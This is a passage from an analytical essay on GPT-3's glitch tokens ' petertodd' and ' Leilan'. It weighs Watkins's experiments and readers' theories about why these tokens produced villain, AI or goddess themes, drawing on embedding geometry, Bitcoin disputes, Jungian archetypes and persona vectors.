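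Before its tokenizer changed in February 2023, ChatGPT often responded to requests for a poem about ' petertodd' with a poem about itself. Watkins at first suspected that it couldn't see the token and thought it was being asked for a poem about nothing. But when he tried blank requests, ChatGPT asked for clarification or wrote over-literal verse about emptiness. *SolidGoldMagikarp III glitch token archaeology* reports that ChatGPT's poems about ' Mechdragon', a monster from Puzzle & Dragons, were also about "I" or AI in general, which again suggests that the effect was not confined to ' petertodd'.

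Part of the association in text-davinci-003 involves Ultron, a robot supervillain from Marvel comics. Almost 25% of the answers about steering civilisation named him, and none of the control answers did. He also appeared in text-davinci-003's haiku about ' petertodd', usually as a saviour. If the model replaced the unfamiliar name with Ultron's, its answers would naturally mention AI. Ultron was also the top comic-book answer in davinci-instruct-beta, so he is one of the few figures that both models linked to the token.

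Two further pieces of evidence are weak. When Watkins asked text-davinci-003 about "petertodd and Negatron", 10% of completions described ' petertodd' as a powerful or renegade AI, or as the creator of one. He notes that Negatron is a samurai character in Power Rangers, not a robot. But the name is one letter away from Megatron, a robot, and he reports no control. At temperature 0, the model also replaced ' petertodd' with "Kurzweil" or "Kerrigan", depending on small changes to the prompt. Watkins connects the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the StarCraft character Kerrigan through the idea of ascending to godhood, but he bases this on only two names.

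### How ' petertodd' turned into other names

Substitution was most visible when Watkins asked text-davinci-003 for poems. His prompt began with the Playground's sample conversation, in which an AI assistant introduces itself. The user then asks for a poem about ' petertodd', and the assistant's reply breaks off after "Sure, here is a poem about", leaving the model to fill in the subject and write the poem.

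Of 2,000 completions, 1,042 mentioned ' Leilan', 488 ' Pyrrha', 485 ' Skydragon' and 168 ' Tsukuyomi'. Some mentioned more than one, since a poem introduced as being about Skydragon might go on to praise Leilan. Only 12 mentioned ' petertodd' (0.6%, although the post gives it as 6%). Watkins found in casual tests that the same model would write a poem about a made-up name, so an unfamiliar subject wasn't enough to make it switch subjects.

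The count is large and Watkins didn't pick the completions, so it is among the most reliable results about the token. But it comes from one wording of the request, and he got significantly different results when he put quotation marks around the name. He ran a broader test in the last weeks before OpenAI withdrew GPT-3, which he describes in *' petertodd''s last stand*. He wrote 96 ways of making the request, from polite to threatening, and combined each with 48 kinds of text, among them a psalm, a dad joke, an obituary and a customer complaint, for a total of 4,608 prompts. As in his reconstruction of the "madness" sentence, he recorded the model's top five next tokens for each prompt and rescaled their scores to add up to 1, so the figures overstate the actual probabilities.

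On average ' Skydragon' scored 0.2215, ' Leilan' 0.2168 and ' Pyrrha' 0.1096, followed by ' Tsukuyomi' and then ' petertodd'. ' Leilan' appeared more than twice as often as ' Skydragon' in the poems, but the two were almost level over the wider range of prompts. The two tests measure different things, because a poem can mention Leilan anywhere and the second test covered only the next token. Even so, the 52% for ' Leilan' is probably specific to the poetry prompt, whereas the tendency to replace ' petertodd' held across many kinds of request.

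Some prompts also favoured ' Leilan' more strongly than the average indicates. Its hundred highest scores ranged from 0.687 to 0.902, while those of ' Skydragon' ranged from 0.504 to 0.615. The choice of name seems to have depended on the tone of the request. A request for a beautiful psalm typically led to Leilan, one for a futuristic blurb to Skydragon, and one for a warning meant to help with "evil plans for world domination" to Ultron. This pattern is less certain than the scores because Watkins had GPT-4 summarise which requests went with which names.

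Other glitch tokens also caused substitutions. Watkins had the impression that ' petertodd' could turn into almost any of them but that none turned into it, though he never measured this. He found an exception in July 2023, when a prompt for a tale about ' gmaxwell' and another glitch token, 'reportprint', produced a story in which ' gmaxwell' and ' petertodd' worked together on Bitcoin.

### Who ' Leilan' is

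In Puzzle & Dragons, Leilan is a fire-element character, a winged woman with flaming swords. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* describes her as having no basis in traditional mythology. Her name belongs to no known goddess, but a commenter who knows the game pointed out that she and three of her siblings represent four Chinese constellations, with Leilan as the red bird.

GPT-3 usually described somebody rather different. In poems by both davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-003, Leilan was a goddess of the moon, beauty and love. Watkins also gave three models the words "Leilan is the archetype of" and counted the themes, using 500 runs for each of the two tuned models:

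| Completions that mention | davinci | davinci-instruct-beta | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a goddess | 43% | 67% | 93% |
| motherhood | 32% | 58% | 66% |
| fertility | 8% | 16% | 87% |
| Mesopotamia | 6% | 1% | 87% |
| war | 15% | 6% | 26% |
| love | 5% | 6% | 15% |
| the moon | 3% | 10% | 8% |

The word "archetype" makes a mythological answer more likely, and Watkins reports no control name for comparison. But the word can't explain why 87% of the text-davinci-003 completions mention Mesopotamia, which has nothing to do with the game.

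A likely source is Tell Leilan, the ruins of a Mesopotamian city in Syria. The site's name contains the token ' Leilan', including its leading space. If the training data held little text from the game, GPT-3 could have learned much of what it associated with the token from articles about the excavation. Such articles might also discuss Ishtar, also called Inanna, a goddess of love, fertility and war whose cult was widespread in the region. Text-davinci-003 called Leilan the patron goddess of Uruk, a title that belongs to Ishtar.

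Nobody outside OpenAI could check this against the training data, and some details don't fit. Davinci and davinci-instruct-beta rarely mentioned Mesopotamia, although they too described a goddess. The lunar theme is also a poor match, because Ishtar's planet was Venus and the main Mesopotamian moon deity was male. It may have come from Tsukuyomi, the Japanese moon god who appears in the same game.

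When Watkins put both tokens in one prompt, "This is the tale of Leilan and petertodd", davinci-instruct-beta often wrote about twin deities of light and dark who had once lived in harmony. text-davinci-003 frequently made the two allies. A tale about two named characters needs some relationship between them, and opposed twins are common in myths, so these stories are weaker evidence about the tokens than the separate counts for each.

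*Exploring the petertodd / Leilan duality in GPT-2 and GPT-J* repeats the exercise on three open models with the same vocabulary, using 250 runs per prompt. Leilan again came out as a mother goddess with links to Mesopotamia, which gives the archaeological explanation some support. ' petertodd' came out milder and more mixed, as a ruler or patriarch in the smallest GPT-2, an ordinary man and sometimes a villain in GPT2-xl, and often a technical expert in GPT-J. A separate prompt for lists of associated words produced more hostile associations.

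However, the method was weak. One prompt called the two tokens archetypes and asked what they represented "respectively", which encourages a model to contrast them. Chatbots then summarised the completions, and two of their summaries for the smallest model call it GPT2-xl.

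## Why the outputs were dark, and not merely random

Scarce training explains why GPT-3 mishandled ' petertodd', but not why the outputs were dark. The same explanation applies to ' SolidGoldMagikarp', which ChatGPT turned into the harmless word "distribute". In his first long post about the token, in April 2023, Watkins wrote that machine learning theory might explain why token 37444 caused erratic behaviour, but not why it caused this kind. He and his readers have since proposed several explanations for the menace. Most concern the token's embedding, which OpenAI never released for GPT-3, so the evidence is indirect.

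### Noise, and readers who find meaning in it

The dark outputs may need no explanation. One reader of the 2023 post suggested that GPT-3 was producing more or less random garbage about a token it had never learned, and warned against treating the results like Tarot cards.

People readily found meaning in the outputs. One reader claimed to know exactly who ' petertodd' was, a "silent oppressor" familiar to anyone who had done much emotional healing work, but another reader who had done such work didn't recognise the figure. Watkins had GPT-4 write letters about the tokens in the voice of Carl Jung, the psychiatrist who held that all cultures share basic figures, or archetypes. In *′ petertodd’’s last stand*, he says that the letters match his own interpretation and that GPT-4 reached it almost independently. But he had told the model to use Jung's theory and make the letters uncanny, after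 a long conversation about the same outputs.

The counts don't fit random outputs. If GPT-3 had given the token a new meaning in each run, villains wouldn't have topped the answers for so many fictional settings, and ' petertodd' wouldn't have led text-davinci-003 to mention AI so much more often than an invented name did.

The dark outputs may still be an accident of the token's embedding, which can be arbitrary and yet the same in every run. If that embedding happened to be one that led the network to produce sinister text, the outputs would be consistently dark for no deeper reason. Watkins also had about 140 glitch tokens to choose from and concentrated on the one with the most striking replies, so its darkness is less surprising than if he had picked the token in advance.

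Luck alone is very unlikely to have put the embedding close to any particular meaning. Two long lists of random numbers, treated as directions, are nearly always almost at right angles. For lists of n numbers, the cosine of the angle between them is typically around 1/√n, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. A GPT-J embedding has 4,096 numbers, which gives a cosine of about 0.016. The best match among 140 random embeddings would reach roughly 0.04, still only two or three degrees from a right angle. The largest GPT-3 model uses even longer lists, which makes close matches rarer. So either some training moved the ' petertodd' embedding towards those of villains, or the network reacted strongly to a very faint resemblance.

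### How GPT-J defines embeddings that match no token

Watkins tested more directly how a model handles an input it hasn't learned. He made embeddings that belonged to no token, inserted them into a prompt asking GPT-J for a typical definition, and ran the model at temperature 0.

The definitions had recurring themes that depended on distance from the average of all token embeddings. Within 0.5 of that centre, the definition was always "a person who is not a member of a group". Around distance 1, where most real tokens are, the definitions also mentioned power and authority, states of being, or the ability to do something. Farther out, they mentioned royalty, religious groups, exclusion, transgression and holes, with animals appearing from about 1.2 and plants from about 2.4. Between roughly 2 and 200, many definitions described small objects, such as "a small flat round yellowish-white piece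 of metal". The definitions hardly ever mentioned modern technology.

When an embedding carries little information, GPT-J evidently defaults to certain subjects, including power and exclusion, which are close to tyranny. Some readers attributed the pattern to the wording of the prompt or to layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside the network. Watkins found neither explanation satisfactory. Few other prompts gave him reliable definitions, but those that did produced nearly the same subjects.

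He expected GPT-3 to behave similarly but couldn't test this without its embeddings. Even if it did, a shared set of default themes couldn't explain why ' petertodd' led to villains and ' Leilan' to a goddess.

### Traces of Bitcoin arguments and hashes

GPT-3's training data may have contained the token just often enough for the model to learn a negative association. In a footnote to *′ petertodd’’s last stand*, Watkins suggests that online hostility towards the developer during disputes about Bitcoin pushed the embedding towards an antagonist figure. If there were only a few examples, a handful of angry threads could have had a large effect, and the association would reflect their tone rather than the developer's conduct.

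An experiment in a comment on the same post shows that GPT-2 had learned something about the token from Bitcoin text. The commenter used a program that searches for prompts likely to make a model produce a chosen token next, and barred ' petertodd' from the prompts. Two of the three published prompts contained "maxwell" or ' gmaxwell'. The continuations were technical and not at all menacing. They looked like chat logs in which developers discussed the value of the blockchain and proof of work, the computation that secures Bitcoin.

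The handle ' gmaxwell' would have been the best test of this explanation. Maxwell believed that the hostile comments were about both him and Todd, so if the explanation is right, his handle should have produced villains too. Watkins used ' gmaxwell' as a control for the AI theme, but he reports no villain counts for it.

Watkins also suspected the influence of internet trolling in general. In one completion, GPT-3 wrote as the creator of a fantasy world and described ' petertodd' as a troll god of the internet. He found this helpful because the training data must have contained a lot of trolling. But that doesn't explain why the model would connect trolling with this token rather than any other.

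Another reader pointed to cryptographic hashes, which are long strings of digits and letters that look random. If ' petertodd' often appeared near hashes in the training data, the text around it would have been almost impossible to predict, meaning it had high statistical entropy. The reader thought this might explain some of the token's odd effects. In one completion consistent with this idea, davinci-instruct-beta counted up from 1 in hexadecimal, the usual notation for hashes, when someone prompted it with the word "abase" followed by the token.

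Yet a token that usually comes before a hash should lead the model to predict digits, not Satan or Sauron. A model doesn't write about entropy merely because a passage is hard to predict. The same reader noted that another glitch token, 'SmartyHeaderCode', often precedes hashes, so running it through the villain prompts would have been a simple test of this explanation.

### "Antagonist" minus "protagonist"

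One commenter proposed that the embedding of ' petertodd' resembled the difference between two words. The idea goes back to word2vec, an older program that represents each word as a vector, typically of 300 numbers. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding "woman" gives a new vector. The program then looks for the word x whose vector has the largest cosine with it:

x = argmax cos(x, king − man + woman)

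The answer is "queen". The difference "woman − man" is something like femininity alone, though it isn't the vector of any word. Adding it to a word moves that word in a feminine direction.

For ' petertodd', the commenter suggested something like this:

(antagonist − protagonist) + 0.2 × (technology − person) + 0.2 × (words starting with N)

The weights are guesses, but the formula accounts for the villains, the AI theme and the spellings that begin with N. It would also explain why GPT-3 could write about the token but not repeat it, since no word matches the vector. The commenter argued that glitch tokens tend to resemble such differences because both are nearer to the centre of the embeddings than ordinary words. This fits GPT-J, but not GPT2-xl, where Rumbelow and Watkins found glitch tokens far from the centre.

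Some of the less frequent answers in Watkins's character tallies suggest that spelling played a part. For the Bible, davinci-instruct-beta named Nimrod nine times and Nadab, a minor priest, four times. It named the giant Antaeus eleven times for Greek mythology and Ant-Man, a hero, five times for comic books. These names begin with N or "Ant", like many of the words the same model substituted for the token. But Satan, Sauron and Voldemort don't, so spelling can't explain the most common answers.

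The commenter's own experiments are less convincing. When asked to translate ' petertodd' into several languages, davinci-instruct-beta gave "enemy" in Czech and "Holocaust denier" in French, but "Feynman" in Chinese. In a list of word equations such as 'bigger' = 'city' − 'town', the model equated the token with 'dictator' − 'president', 'antagonist' − 'protagonist' and 'reference' − 'word'. The commenter conceded that this proved nothing. The model was generating plausible equations, not reading out its own embedding. It also wrote 'queen' − 'king' = 'man' − 'woman', which is backwards. If 'antagonist' − 'protagonist' were backwards too, the token would be linked to a hero rather than a villain.

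Researchers have mostly failed to find a single dimension that separates opposites in word embeddings. One group could tell antonyms from synonyms with high accuracy, but only with a method far more complicated than subtraction. A particular pair of words may still give a useful direction, but "antagonist − protagonist" does not necessarily mean "villain" in general.

Another reader proposed testing the explanation by feeding a chosen vector directly into the network instead of the token. The explanation would gain support if "antagonist − protagonist" produced dark stories and the differences between neutral words did not. OpenAI's interface accepted only text, so nobody outside the company could run this test on GPT-3.

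The test is possible with GPT-J, but Watkins found that the nearest tokens to ' petertodd' in that model were all innocuous. For ' Leilan', after he removed the glitch tokens that were close to everything, the nearest was ' Metatron'. In fan fiction based on Puzzle & Dragons, Metatron is an angel who fights on Leilan's side, so the closeness of the two tokens may come from training text about the game.

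### Watkins's two archetypes

In *′ petertodd’’s last stand*, Watkins proposes what he calls a vague hypothesis. He supposes that GPT-3 had learned one direction for a mixture of two of Jung's archetypes, the hostile Shadow and the disruptive Trickster, and another for the Great Mother. The embedding of ' petertodd' somehow ended up near the first direction and that of ' Leilan' near the second, so ' petertodd' made the model's writing darker and ' Leilan' made it sweeter.

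He bases the idea of learned directions on his work with GPT-J. Besides the probes for first letters, he trained probes to sort tokens by the Tarot card that GPT-4 associated with each one, and found this easy. But he gives no accuracy figures, and he suspects that characters from Shakespeare or *The Simpsons* would have worked almost as well. If so, the result shows that GPT-J's embeddings contain a lot of information about meaning, not that the model sorts the world into archetypes.

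Later research gives better evidence that some directions in a model's internal activations correspond to character traits. In 2025, Anthropic published a method for finding these directions, which it calls persona vectors. Its researchers averaged a model's activations over answers that showed a trait, such as evil, and subtracted the average over answers that didn't. Adding the resulting vector to the activations strengthened the trait. It is therefore plausible that GPT-3 also had a direction for malice.

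But this doesn't show that ' petertodd' lay near such a direction. The Anthropic researchers studied newer, open models and deliberately calculated the vectors from many answers. The vectors came from activations deep inside the network, whereas a token's embedding enters at the beginning. To test the claim, someone would have to compare the embedding of ' petertodd', or the activations it caused, with a malice direction in GPT-3 itself. Watkins could only suggest that the Bitcoin disputes might have put the token there.

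Watkins's comparison of ' petertodd' with a steering vector is also looser than it first appears. In 2023, Alex Turner and colleagues showed that a vector made from a single word, such as "wedding", could change the subject of what GPT2-xl wrote. They recorded the model's activations for the word, multiplied them by a chosen strength, and added them to the activations for an unrelated prompt. Watkins thought ' petertodd' did much the same to a harmless folktale.

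However, any word in a prompt influences what follows. A story about Satan and a duck would probably turn dark too, without any unusual mechanism. The comparison describes how strongly the token affected the text, but it doesn't explain why the text was dark.

### The ' Leilan' interviews

In the last weeks before OpenAI withdrew GPT-3, Watkins generated more than 6,000 pages of interviews with ' Leilan'. He hoped they would help researchers find the goddess direction in future models. GPT-4 played a podcast host in most of them, and one of the three GPT-3 models wrote the answers. A program passed the growing transcript between the two models until GPT-4 ended the session. When a transcript became too long, the program replaced the middle with a note about corrupted text.

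The opening prompt described ' Leilan' as an entity that had surfaced in a language model in 2026, perhaps from an archetype in its training data. It associated her with lunar goddesses, compassion and the protection of children, and quoted a GPT-3 poem that called her a goddess. Any capable model would probably continue in that role, whatever name the prompt used.

Watkins used GPT-4 partly to avoid the accusation that a human had asked leading questions, but GPT-4 asked them too. He had told it to play a host with experience of yoga and meditation. In one interview, the host asked whether mindfulness, yoga or meditation might become central to a future society. text-davinci-003 replied that it could certainly envision this and named all three practices again.

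Watkins argues that the character was coherent, at least in the passages he had read. He also reports that it noticeably disintegrated when he ran the same program on GPT-3.5, which splits ' Leilan' into different tokens. That is suggestive, but he changed the model as well as the tokens. Putting an invented name into the same prompt on the same GPT-3 model would have been more informative, but he doesn't report doing this. He acknowledges that the interview format would have produced interesting text without a glitch token, and he leaves open whether he was seeing patterns that weren't there.

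### The same tokens in other models

GPT-2 and GPT-J have the same token, but neither associated it with villains as consistently as GPT-3 did. So neither the spelling of the name nor the token's place in the vocabulary is enough to explain the dark outputs. Watkins thinks the other models are too small to show the effect reliably. Differences in training text, or accidents of training, could also explain the difference.

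' Leilan', by contrast, remained a mother goddess in these models. If the comparison is reliable despite its leading prompts, it weakens the idea that the two tokens form a natural pair, because only ' Leilan' kept its character across models.

One reader of the 2023 post predicted that every large language model would have its own ' petertodd' under another name, because the figure behind it was so important in human language. Another reader objected that this treated a flaw in the tokenizer like a repressed thought.

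The few later examples give the prediction little support. When a commenter asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for stories about ' ForCanBeConverted', a glitch token in their newer vocabulary, the models treated it as an ordinary word such as "impossible" or "innovate" and wrote formulaic stories rather than sinister ones. The commenter thought that tuning might have made these models blander, so a base model would be a fairer test. The large surveys of glitch tokens in open models don't test the prediction, because they measured only whether a model could repeat a token and didn't examine the kind of story it told.

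### Instruction tuning and the model's picture of itself

Tuning can't have been the original source of the darkness, because base davinci already wrote cruel stories about ' petertodd'. But tuning may explain why text-davinci-003 was so much kinder. Watkins attributes the change from anti-hero to hero to this training. A simpler possibility is that the model had learned to be pleasant about everyone. When Watkins asked the model for poems about invented names, it usually praised courage if the name sounded male, beauty if female, and mystery if neither.

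The examples OpenAI used for tuning probably never contained ' petertodd'. If so, tuning would have changed the token's embedding very little, and mainly changed how the rest of the network processed it. The old association with villains could have survived despite the friendlier style. The haiku that cast the villain Ultron as a saviour are consistent with this.

The commenter who proposed the word difference also suggested that the model might be describing itself. A language model might develop an internal representation of itself, and an unused token might accidentally activate it. This would fit ChatGPT's poems about itself and text-davinci-003's frequent references to AI. Another reader found that when davinci-instruct-beta was told to ask ' petertodd' something, it usually answered in the first person, as if it were ' petertodd' itself.

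But the commenter doubted the idea, because it seemed unlikely that GPT-3 had such a developed representation of itself or that an unused token would trigger it. Many of the prompts also introduced an AI assistant or asked the model to speak for the token, which would encourage such answers anyway. And text-davinci-003 could write about Ultron, or AI in general, without writing about itself.

A later report about GPT-4 has the same weakness. A reader of *′ petertodd’’s last stand* found that the model often took ' davidjl' to mean "DALL-E", the name of OpenAI's image generator, which also begins with "da". When the reader asked how a language model might represent itself using ' davidjl', GPT-4 replaced the token with "I", but the reader had already prompted it to talk about itself.
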